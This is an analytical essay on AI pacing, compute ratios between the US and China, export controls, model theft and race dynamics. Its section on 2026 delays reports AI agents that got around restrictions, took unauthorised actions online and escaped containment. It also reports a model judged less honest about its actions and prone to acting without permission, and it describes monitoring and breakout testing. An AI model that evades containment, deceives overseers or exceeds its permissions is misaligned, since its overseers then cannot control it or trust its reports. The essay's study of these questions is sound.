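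If China kept its full speed and the lead was only four months, the plan would work only if safety research were slightly more productive than the example implies. A lead of 24 months, the top of Anthropic's range, would leave much more room for error. But nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in this sense, and the model can't confirm the guess behind the standard value. Gan derives that value from the group's guess that its risk limit would reduce the danger from 75% to 40%, and assumes that a year's pause with the usual small share of safety work would achieve the same reduction.

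In the example, a pause in which companies use all their computing power for customers, like the one the AI Futures Project suggests as a first step, produces less than a quarter as much safety knowledge per month as one that moves research computing to safety. But under the plan that leaves an 8% risk, customers get no service for 30 months, which eliminates the value of the first two years and 13% of the value over five. If safety research is as productive as the example implies, a version that starts with seven and a half months of safety research would lose 4% of the five-year value.

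A monthly limit can also permit a high total risk. If the companies stayed at Gan's limit for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly higher than if they raced. In the plan, the total is only 8% because the companies stay well below the limit until near the end. A regulator would need to limit the total risk too, or watch how long companies stay near the monthly limit.

The rule on computing power would use up much more of the lead than the rule on older models. In Gan's scenario, a company that uses 25% of its computing power for safety can use 7.7% for capability research and finish exactly a year late, which is the whole lead. The 5% in the AI Futures Project's proposal would delay the company by more than a year, unless published safety research also helped to improve the models, as the group expects. For the rule on older models to use up the whole year, the models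 would have to be 21 months old instead of nine.

In the model, a leader also gains little by saving its pause for late in development. At full speed, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, so safety knowledge gained earlier protects against nearly all of it. A year's pause at the start, with research computing moved to safety, reduces the risk from 75% to 15%, and no later start does better. Waiting helps noticeably only if stronger AI models make safety research more productive and half of what researchers learn early becomes useless later. Even then, starting after nine months leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for starting at once.

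This model starts at the Automated Coder, so an "early" pause still comes after AI has taken over programming. The alignment roadmap for AI 2040 recommends pausing somewhat later, when AI can take over research. It also predicts that AI will speed up safety research by more than the factor of three that Gan tests. If the speedup is large enough, a later pause could be much better, provided that companies can control their systems until then.

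## The argument that the American lead lies in computing power

Amodei and Gan both use months of research to measure how much of its lead the United States can give up. Avi Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought in October 2026, thinks this is the wrong measure. Parrack assumes that pacing would make AI safer and asks only whether it would cause the United States to lose its position. Parrack concludes that this looks unlikely, because the real American advantage is a "multiyear lead on compute". Parrack would cap the computing power that companies use for research but let them continue serving customers. A company under this cap may lose its research lead, but it keeps its chips and can speed up again later.

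At Parrack's ratio of nine to one, China would need two years to reach the present American total if its total tripled every year, and just over three if it doubled. If it grew 4.2-fold a year, the growth rate of frontier training runs, it would need 18 months. The term "multiyear" therefore fits if China's total at most triples each year.

### How chips turn into research speed

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier developers, so Parrack also compares individual companies. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks might make its research about 1.9 times as fast if the two companies' AI is equally capable. The advantage in speed is smaller than the advantage in computing power because many research tasks have to wait for the results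 of other tasks.

If speed rises with computing power to the power p, then 3.5^p = 1.9, and

p = ln 1.9 / ln 3.5 = 0.51.

Speed increases almost exactly with the square root of computing power, so doubling the speed takes about four times the computing power. The table applies this rule to an American company that cuts back its research. It assumes that both companies would otherwise use the same share of their chips for research, and it does not account for copying.

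| American research computing, relative to the Chinese company's | Share of its usual research computing | Relative speed | Change in the American lead over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 100% | 1.9 | 11 months longer |
| Twice | 57% | 1.4 | 5 months longer |
| Equal | 29% | 1 | None |
| Half | 14% | 0.7 | 4 months shorter |
| None | 0% | 0 | 12 months shorter |

An American company could therefore match its Chinese counterpart with 29% of the computing power it usually uses for research. Parrack also suggests using twice as much as China for research, which would still lengthen the lead and free 43% of the usual amount for safety and security.

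The 29% doesn't depend on the square root, because two equally skilled companies with equal computing power should work at the same speed. The exponent determines how much speed a company loses by cutting its research computing. If it were 0.3, 3.5 times the chips would make research only 1.5 times as fast, and a company that cut its research computing to 29% would lose less than a third of its speed. A low exponent would make the American advantage less valuable and a cap on research computing less effective.

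### Evidence for the square root

AI companies spend most of their computing power on experiments, according to Epoch AI, partly because they need large tests to learn whether a method works at scale. This suggests that chips matter a good deal. But a shortage of chips pushes companies to try risky ideas that could save a lot of computing power, while a company with much larger training runs has more to lose if such an idea fails.

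Growth over time isn't enough to determine the exponent. If research computing had grown as fast as training runs, research speed would have roughly doubled every year since 2018 under a square-root rule. The best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index accelerated much more slowly, rising by about 0.9 points a month from March 2023 to April 2025 and 2.2 points a month from April to November 2026. That could be because the exponent is lower or because new ideas get harder to find. Parrack's ratio avoids this problem by comparing two companies at the same level of capability.

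The American lead over China is a better test. According to the table, a leading American company should gain 11 months on its Chinese counterpart every year, but most estimates of the lead in 2026 are still between four and eight months. In the forum thread *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026), a commenter points out that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, scored 162 on Epoch's index, a score GPT-5.5 Pro had first passed exactly six months earlier. Either extra chips add less speed than Parrack thinks, or Chinese companies make up most of the difference by copying.

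The second explanation fits the evidence on distillation. It would also mean that China's own research runs at about 53% of American speed (1 divided by 1.9). If China slowed to that speed as soon as American development stopped, a six-month lead would last about 11 months, close to the year that the AI Futures Project expects. However, both figures are rough judgements, so their agreement is weak evidence.

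Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, also estimate the effect of a cap. In their example, pacing cuts the share of a company's computing power used for capability research from 64% to 19% and raises the share used for customers from 19% to 51%. By the square-root rule, the company's research would run at 54% of its former speed, almost the same as for the Chinese counterpart in Parrack's estimate. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Going from 64% to 15% would roughly halve research speed, so their estimate fits the rule if the explosion would otherwise take about a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place.

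### Where 17 to 1 comes from

Parrack's other argument doesn't depend on research speed. If American and Chinese AI were equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many copies to do economic and military work. Parrack calls nine "something of a floor" and gets to 17 as follows:

1. China has one unit of computing power and the United States has nine.
2. China uses half a unit for research, which leaves half a unit for everything else.
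3. The United States matches China's half unit of research, which leaves 8.5 units.
4. 8.5 divided by 0.5 is 17.

This calculation assumes that China's research is matched only once. If several American companies each matched all of it, the ratio would be 18 minus the number of companies, or 15 with three companies. The increase from nine comes almost entirely from China using half its chips for research. If China used a tenth, the ratio would be just under ten.

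Parrack argues that the extra copies could provide several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker. The number of copies is a reasonable measure of how much routine work a country can do, but a less reliable measure of its safety, since an attacker may need to succeed only once. The copies also have to be aligned, because if the model had hidden aims, running nine times as many copies would give it more opportunities to act on them.

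### Whether the ratio is really nine to one

Most other estimates are lower, such as the seven to one in Freedom Frequency. A chart in RAND's 2025 article shows the United States with 77% of total capacity and China with 12%, or 6.4 to one. *Recursive Self-Denial*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, gives a ratio of six to one for 2027 before any tightening of controls. That figure counts all the computing power available to Chinese firms.

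Smuggling is a major source of uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. If Parrack's ratio of nine to one assumes the median, the low estimate would raise it to 11 to one and the high estimate would lower it to six to one. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. That much power would run about a million H100s, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each including servers and cooling, so the true figure may be above Epoch's median.

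A reasonable range for the national ratio is therefore six to nine. If the ratio between companies fell in proportion, a national ratio of six would give the American company 2.3 times the computing power and about 1.5 times the speed of its counterpart. Parrack's argument would still work, but with a smaller margin.

### What happens when AI does the research

As long as people do the research, extra chips allow more experiments but don't add researchers. Once AI does the research, extra chips can do both. *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026) summarizes this argument and credits earlier versions to Lennart Heim of RAND and to the Institute for Progress, which calls computing power "America's asymmetric advantage". As an illustration, suppose research speed grows with the number of chips raised to the power 0.3 when chips only run experiments, and to the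 power 0.6 when they also run AI researchers. A country with 3.5 times the chips would then do research 2.1 times as fast, rather than 1.5 times.

The best recent evidence comes from METR's evaluation of Anthropic. *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that the company's overall progress in capabilities doubled between October 2025 and October 2026, measured on an internal version of Epoch's index. Staff informally reported a twelvefold increase in researchers' productivity. O’Shei argues that AI can write code and prepare an experiment in hours instead of days, but researchers still have to wait for chips to run it. This could explain why progress only doubled, though staff may also have overestimated the gain in productivity. Readers can't check much of this, because the public report omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

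Some methods also work better in larger training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a made-up example of a method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. If the benefit grows steadily with scale, a company with 3.5 times the computing power would get about 15% more from the same method. Davidson concludes that this dependence on scale makes an intelligence explosion driven by software alone less likely, but probably only slightly. Such an explosion would be the best opportunity for a follower with few chips and a stolen model.

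Automated research affects the lead in months and the capability gap differently. Suppose an American company is six months ahead of a Chinese one when it builds an AI that speeds up research. The Chinese company gets the same speed-up when it reaches that level, but the American company is still 1.9 times as fast because of its chips. The table shows the lead after each company has made as much further progress as the American company used to make in a year.

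| Speed-up from AI | Time the American company needs | Time the Chinese company needs | Lead afterwards | Lead afterwards if China copied the AI at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 23 months | 17 months | 11 months |
| 2 times | 6 months | 11 months | 11 months | 5 months |
| 10 times | 5 weeks | 10 weeks | 7 months | 1 month |
| 50 times | 1 week | 2 weeks | 6 months | 1 week |

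With a tenfold speed-up, the American lead grows by only a month, but a six-month lead then represents five years of progress at the earlier pace. Automated research would therefore make a leader that keeps its model secret far more capable than its rival. If the follower copies the model, it skips the six-month wait, and the leader, with its extra chips, is then only a month ahead by the end of the period.

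Rhodium Group describes the main disagreement over export policy as one about fully automated AI research. Anthropic and other supporters of strict controls think it could give the leader a decisive advantage, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others regard it as another step in normal development. METR's result resembles the second row of the table, in which chips can still add several months to the lead during a year's worth of progress.

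### If China pools its chips

Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its computing power and the United States could not. The American advantage in AI workers would remain, because it depends on national totals, but the advantage in research might not. If the best Chinese company has less than 29% of China's computing power, a pooled project would have more than the leading American company. If that share were 20%, the project would have 1.4 times as much as the American company, which would do research at 83% of the project's speed.

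*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, finds that China has enough chips to match a leading American training cluster of about 100,000 chips, and might be able to match clusters of 300,000 to 500,000. But it projects that a single frontier model will need millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue. Epoch's smuggling estimate implies that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s by the end of 2025, so pooling its chips would be most useful to China in the next few years, unless it can get many more.

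The AI Futures Project expected the United States to stay ahead even if China pooled almost all its chips and American companies hardly pooled theirs. Its estimates for single companies make this less certain. Google, with about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, would be slightly ahead of a Chinese project with the 12% in RAND's chart. OpenAI, with 5 to 10%, would be behind. Parrack's case for a research advantage is therefore weak if China pools its chips, unless Google is in the lead or the American government can combine several companies' chips. Pooling would take time and might be visible from outside, so the United States could respond before it was complete.

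### If export controls fail

Parrack also asks what happens if the United States slows down and its export controls then fail. Rhodium Group has estimated the ratio of American to Chinese computing power under strict controls and under a more transactional policy that lets Chinese firms rent chips through American cloud companies. The table is based on the assumption that the ratio between companies changes in proportion to the national one.

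| Year and policy | China's own chip production | National ratio | American research speed, relative to the Chinese company's | Share of research computing needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027, strict | Any | 12 | 2.2 | 21% |
| 2030, strict | Weak | 17 | 2.6 | 15% |
| 2030, strict | Strong | 5 | 1.4 | 51% |
| 2030, transactional | Weak | 5 | 1.4 | 51% |
| 2030, transactional | Strong | 3 | 1.1 | 86% |

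In the worst case, an American company would need 86% of its research computing just to match its Chinese counterpart, leaving little for safety. Even under strict controls, the ratio of American to Chinese computing would be only five if Chinese factories did well. The advantage is therefore more secure for a slowdown in 2027 than for one in 2030. In November 2026 the Commerce Department closed the loophole that let Chinese developers rent American chips abroad, which makes the transactional outcome less likely if officials enforce the rule.

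### If the United States loses its lead by accident

If an American company slowed down too much and fell three months behind, then by Parrack's figures it could catch up in just over three months at full speed, provided its AI were as good as its rival's. But a rival that is ahead would have better AI to help with its research. As a rough estimate based on METR's result, if better AI caused the whole doubling of Anthropic's progress, being three months ahead would make a company about 19% faster. The American speed advantage would then fall from 1.9 to about 1.6, and catching up would take up to five months.

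A small mistake therefore looks recoverable for now, as long as the company notices it. Abu Baker similarly argues that American companies could slow down for about a month without losing their lead, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could arrange this among themselves.

A mistake during an intelligence explosion would be much harder to correct. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain gives up a model that speeds up research 70-fold for a safer one that speeds it up only 20-fold. By the square-root rule, OpenBrain would need about 12 times its rival's computing power to make up for that 3.5-fold difference in speed. Parrack's figure for the advantage in computing power, 3.5 times, is far below that. Many of the plans call for a pause at about this stage.

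### If China steals the model

Extra chips don't protect a company from theft. Parrack acknowledges that the American lead is "functionally illusory" if China can copy or steal what it needs. Parrack and the AI Futures Project both see pacing as a way to gain time for better security, but the extra time would help only if companies improved their security before the theft.

After a theft, the United States could still run more copies of the model and build a new lead. At full speed, a company with Parrack's advantage would need nearly seven months to get six months ahead again. If it used only twice as much computing power for research as its rival, it would need 14 months. It would have to prevent another theft throughout that time, and would have little lead to spend if it discovered a serious safety problem early on. The lead grows back more slowly in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain is only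 two months ahead six months after China steals its model.

Even if the company rebuilt its lead, China would still have the stolen model. If the Americans had slowed down because they thought the model might be misaligned, China's copy would lack the extra safety work. The United States could run nine times as many copies, but that would not stop China from using its own copy to build a more capable successor.

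## Delays at American developers in 2026 and what they cost

The plans and models discussed so far deal with hypothetical slowdowns, but OpenAI and Anthropic both lost some time between June and November 2026, mostly for safety or security reasons. Parrack writes that OpenAI lost "weeks to months" to failed training runs, pauses and a cancelled release. The known dates suggest that it lost weeks of research.

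| Delay | Dates in 2026 | Length | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government hold on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June to 1 July | 19 days | Customers' access |
| OpenAI's first training pause | From late July | 2 weeks | Reinforcement learning on models it planned to release |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest training run | Until 28 August | Up to 5½ weeks | That run |
| Anthropic's partial pause | From about late July | Several weeks | Riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models |
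| Slower release of GPT-6 Astra | 7 August (announcement) to 3 September | About 4 weeks | Release and some development |
| OpenAI's second training pause | 25 September to 1 October | 6 days | Training of its most capable models |
| Dropped release of GPT-6.1 Astra | October (planned) to 17 November (next Astra model) | 2½ to 7 weeks | Release |

### Two pauses and a dropped release

Before each of OpenAI's pauses, AI agents it was training or testing had got around restrictions and taken unauthorised actions on the internet.

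OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a further reason for the first pause: its next major model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. The company stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release for two weeks while it secured its research systems. It held back its largest planned run for longer and used smaller runs to test its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the largest run restarted on 28 August, but not when the hold began. If OpenAI stopped the run on 20 July, when it discovered the first incident, the hold lasted 39 days.

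Other research continued. OpenAI soon set up a more restricted way for models to run code, then decided job by job what could resume, giving priority to safety and alignment. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra, at first only to selected businesses (Semafor, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026).

OpenAI announced its second pause on 25 September. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that an incident five days earlier had revealed a gap in the company's new controls. Training resumed on 1 October, six days after the announcement, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If work stopped on the day of the incident, the pause lasted 11 days. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) adds that ChatGPT kept running normally, but that OpenAI would abandon the affected training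 run and start a new one. The company therefore also lost any progress it did not carry over from the old run.

During this pause, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more prone to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). The next Astra model, GPT-6.2, came out on 17 November.

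### What OpenAI did with the time

Most of the work that OpenAI reported in August was on containment and monitoring. The company isolated risky jobs from the internet and from each other, and removed shared services that an AI might exploit. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. Staff are supposed to stop a job if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert is a false alarm.

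OpenAI also extended its alignment training to more stages of development, and the results for GPT-6 Astra looked good. The company tested models on very hard hacking tasks where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to several long-running projects, so a pause of a few weeks can't account for all of the improvement.

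The improvement also didn't last. Less than a month after releasing what it called its most aligned model to date, OpenAI judged the successor too deceptive to release. The new containment had also failed by then, although the monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes of the September incident, according to 北京商报. OpenAI used the second pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws the agents found.

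In a few weeks, OpenAI built better alarms and fixed known weaknesses, but it did not find a method that reliably kept its next model honest. This matters for plans that rely on a short pause, because they need alignment to hold from one generation of AI to the next. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but said that serious preventative controls "still seem to be missing" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

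### Anthropic's position in August

In a 186-page risk report published on 14 August, Anthropic argued that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards. Four days later OpenAI disclosed a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* called this a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious in public. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but withdrew that commitment in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

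In practice the two companies acted more alike than this suggests. At the beginning of September, Anthropic revealed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, after incidents of its own. Most of this training had since resumed, with new software to detect and block attempts to escape. The pause probably included 14 August, so Anthropic was slowing some work for safety at about the time it argued that it had no need to pause. It did not strictly contradict itself, because it had stopped only part of the training.

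Anthropic was also less certain than the report's conclusion suggests. It said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2, a stronger internal model, than in the assessments in its earlier reports. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) noted that Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in ability. The case against a pause therefore depended heavily on the safeguards working.

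### The government hold in June

Anthropic's earlier delay was involuntary. On 12 June the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. To comply, the company switched off both models for every customer, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A US official confirmed the order to Bloomberg (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

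The government feared that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the one technique it had seen revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again by 1 July, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

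The order mainly delayed sales. Anthropic had already built the models, and the order did not stop it from training new ones. Research may still have slowed if foreign employees lost access to the company's best tools.

### Delayed releases and delayed research

A company that holds back a finished model keeps its lead in capability because its staff can still use the model to develop the next one. Anthropic, for example, said it had no plans to release Model 2 but could continue to learn from it. Withholding a model costs revenue, which may eventually reduce spending on research, but in the meantime rivals get closer only if the company also delays its research.

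A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release of GPT-6 Astra had slipped by "a certain number of weeks", first because of the pause and then because OpenAI took extra time to make it safe. Comparisons of public models can't show how much of the delay came from each cause.

OpenAI's two training pauses add up to about 20 days, which is 8 to 16% of a four-to-eight-month American lead over China. For the largest run, the loss could be as much as 45 days, which is 18 to 37% of that lead and almost as long as the typical seven-week lead of one American company over the next. These figures are upper limits on the delay to OpenAI's research as a whole, because other work continued, but they leave out the abandoned run.

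The new monitoring might delay OpenAI more than the pauses. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. If it covered all of OpenAI's research, and research speed grew with the square root of computing power, research would be about 9% slower, a loss of about a month every year. The actual delay is probably shorter, since the monitoring covers only some of the work.

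### The rankings before and after

The scores from earlier sections allow a rough comparison of American and Chinese models on either side of the pauses:

| Measure | Before the pauses | After the pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Leading American models, Epoch index | 160 (Fable 5, July) | 169 (GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, October) |
| Leading Chinese model, Epoch index | 155.5 (Kimi K3, July) | 162 (Kimi K3.1 Pro, October) |
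| Gap | 4.5 points | 7 points |
| Time since American models were at the Chinese level | 4.4–5.3 months | 6 months |
| Gap according to Bloomberg Intelligence | 6% (June) | About 3% (October) |

The American lead grew slightly on Epoch's index. The growth may not be real, because Kimi K3's score was preliminary and Epoch changed its scoring in the meantime, but the index shows no sign that the lead shrank. Bloomberg Intelligence's figures suggest that the gap narrowed, but it had already shrunk by three percentage points between May and June, before OpenAI paused anything.

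Chinese developers continued to improve their models. Moonshot gained 6.5 points from Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro in just over three months. That is about 2 points a month, close to the American rate of 2.2. Their progress doesn't settle whether followers would slow down if the leader stopped, because American companies kept releasing stronger models that others could copy. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna in the week before it canceled GPT-6.1 Astra (Gangwar 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

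OpenAI's American rivals also kept releasing models. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) observed that OpenAI had been releasing models more slowly than its rivals and open-weight developers. GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on Epoch's index in October, but Anthropic took the lead with Fable 5.2 on 9 November. GPT-6.1 Astra might have kept OpenAI in front for some of that time. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it said beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Dropping GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have hurt OpenAI's place in the public rankings for weeks rather than permanently.

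It is unclear whether any customers left. Nolan describes both companies as trying not to slow down so much that customers go elsewhere, but does not report that any did. The June hold gave rivals the best opportunity to win customers, since Anthropic's customers had to use other models. Bove thought the return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had restored the earlier balance between companies.

All of these comparisons may be too early. A model released in September or October depends largely on research done before or during the summer, so the pauses may affect only models released later. The delays were short, and only two companies had them. Other causes, such as new training methods or the timing of a single strong release, can easily change the rankings more than a few weeks of lost work would. The national lead depends on the best American company, so a delay at OpenAI doesn't reduce it while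 Anthropic is level or ahead.

### Whether a steadier pace would save time

Parrack argues that deliberate pacing might not slow the United States down, because a company that moved more steadily could avoid setbacks like these. The September pause gives this some support, because OpenAI had resumed training in August with controls that turned out to have a gap, and had to stop again within weeks.

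But a slower pace would have saved little time in 2026. If OpenAI lost 20 to 45 days of research, a slower pace that prevented all of the delays would have saved time overall only if it reduced the company's speed by less than about 5 to 12% over the year. A cap on research computing like Larsen and Dean's, which would roughly halve research speed, would lose far more time than it saved. This could change if accidents became more serious, since a company might then have to stop for months.

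OpenAI paused training after an accident and resumed when it thought its safeguards were good enough. It too did not base the length of the pause on how much of its lead it could give up. It expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). In the same week, President Trump gave the American lead as a reason not to slow down, telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was "leading China by a lot" and intended to stay ahead.

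## What happens if the lead disappears

The delays of 2026 set OpenAI and Anthropic back a few weeks, and the United States kept its lead. The lead could run out during a longer pause, or a theft could end it in a day. The former leader would then have only what it had gained by that point, and would need another way to keep the race from becoming more dangerous.

### Three ways to lose a lead

A follower may catch up gradually as it gets more chips or improves its own research. The leader can see this coming in tests of public models, and it keeps its safety staff, their tests and any unreleased models. The loss mainly hurts plans that save the lead for late in development. If a company is six months ahead, plans to pause in a year and loses a quarter of a month of its lead each month, it will have three months left when it pauses. By the alignment roadmap's formula, three months at that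 late stage would still be worth at least eight months of safety research without AI, so waiting could be the better choice. If the lead shrinks twice as fast, none of it will be left. A government following Plan B could tighten chip controls or combine its companies' chips, but a company following Plan C can do neither.

A theft gives the model to one rival, while a public release gives it to everyone, including the leader's competitors at home. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a tabletop game in which teams play governments and AI companies. Theft of model weights or algorithms was one of the most common events in these sessions. After a real theft, the leader would still have more chips and could build a new lead, but this would take months. The stolen model would keep its alignment training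 unless the new owner undid it, but it would no longer be subject to the leader's monitoring and restrictions. A theft would therefore do more damage to a plan that relies mostly on containing a dangerous model than to one that has made the model itself safer.

A leader that overestimates its lead may fall behind without warning. Estimates of the American lead in 2026 ranged from about one month to eight months. Suppose a leader thinks its lead is equally likely to be any length from two to eight months, and its rival keeps working at full speed. A two-month pause would not put the leader behind, but a four-month pause would have a one in three chance of doing so, and a six-month pause a two in three chance. The leader could pause for a month at a time and test its rival's latest released models before extending the pause, but it would still have to guess how capable the unreleased ones were.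 If it fell behind, its safety research would protect people from the new leader's AI only if the new leader used it.

### How knowledge and numbers make a race more dangerous

The best-known model of a close race is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

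A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the size of the lead determines how safe the winner is. Call the lead over the second team Δ. To win, the second team would have to cut its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety, and its expected payoff would be about s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it can expect s(1 − e). Cutting corners is not worth it as long as

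s ≤ Δ / e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of s = Δ / e, where Δ is its lead and e is the level of enmity, or full safety if the lead is larger than e. With a lead of 0.3, it chooses 30% safety at the highest enmity and 60% at half that enmity. If the lead disappears, the leader takes no precautions.

Their formulas give these chances of disaster at the highest enmity. A larger µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

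| µ | Teams | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 8 | 2 | 0% | 2.1% | 12% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 1.6% | 27% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

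Knowledge of teams' capabilities also raises the danger, because a leader that sees a close rival cuts its precautions. When teams are less hostile to each other, however, it can be safer for them to know everyone's capability than only their own.

These results depend on each team choosing its safety level once. In the model, teams can't respond to each other's choices, slow down for a while or make a deal. The model supports the view that a vanishing lead is dangerous, but it leaves out most of what companies and governments could do about it.

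### Whether people who fall behind take more risks

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 people, recruited online and playing in 172 pairs. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate reward. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, but the winner's risk of losing everything rose with how often they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

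Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two hypotheses in advance, and both failed. Players behaved much the same whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and a separate test of their attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied their rivals. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just done so.

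The effect in the title is much weaker:

| Analysis | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe, per step behind | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, including the player's first choice | 34% higher | 0.048 |
| Full model, without the first choice | 27% higher | 0.113 |
| Simple model, without the first choice | 10% lower | Between 0.05 and 0.1 |

Only the first result is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, and only barely. The two increases also apply only when both players had just chosen Safe. If a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, being behind was associated with lower odds of choosing Unsafe again. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that people match a rival's recklessness, but poor evidence that falling behind makes them reckless. Players also risked only their own ruin, whereas a misaligned AI might ruin both sides.

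### When racing and pacing are both stable

In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). The economists Fudenberg and Koh have studied in two papers why companies that would favour such a pause might keep racing.

The later paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a complete stop to full speed. Safety knowledge advances by itself at a fraction g of full speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds what current safety knowledge covers, a disaster could end both firms' profits. Progress at full speed raises a firm's own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a rate β.

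Both firms can race, or both can keep pace with safety. Either pattern is an equilibrium if neither firm can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. If the risk is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, which patterns are stable depends on two differences in profit growth. Both firms' profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) when they race together than when they pace together. A firm that slows to the pace of safety while its rival keeps racing gives up a larger amount of growth, (1 − g)α.

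As an illustration, suppose α is 3% a month, β is 2% and safety advances at half of full speed:

| Risk of disaster per month | Stable patterns |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1.5% | Racing and pacing |
| Above 1.5% | Pacing only |

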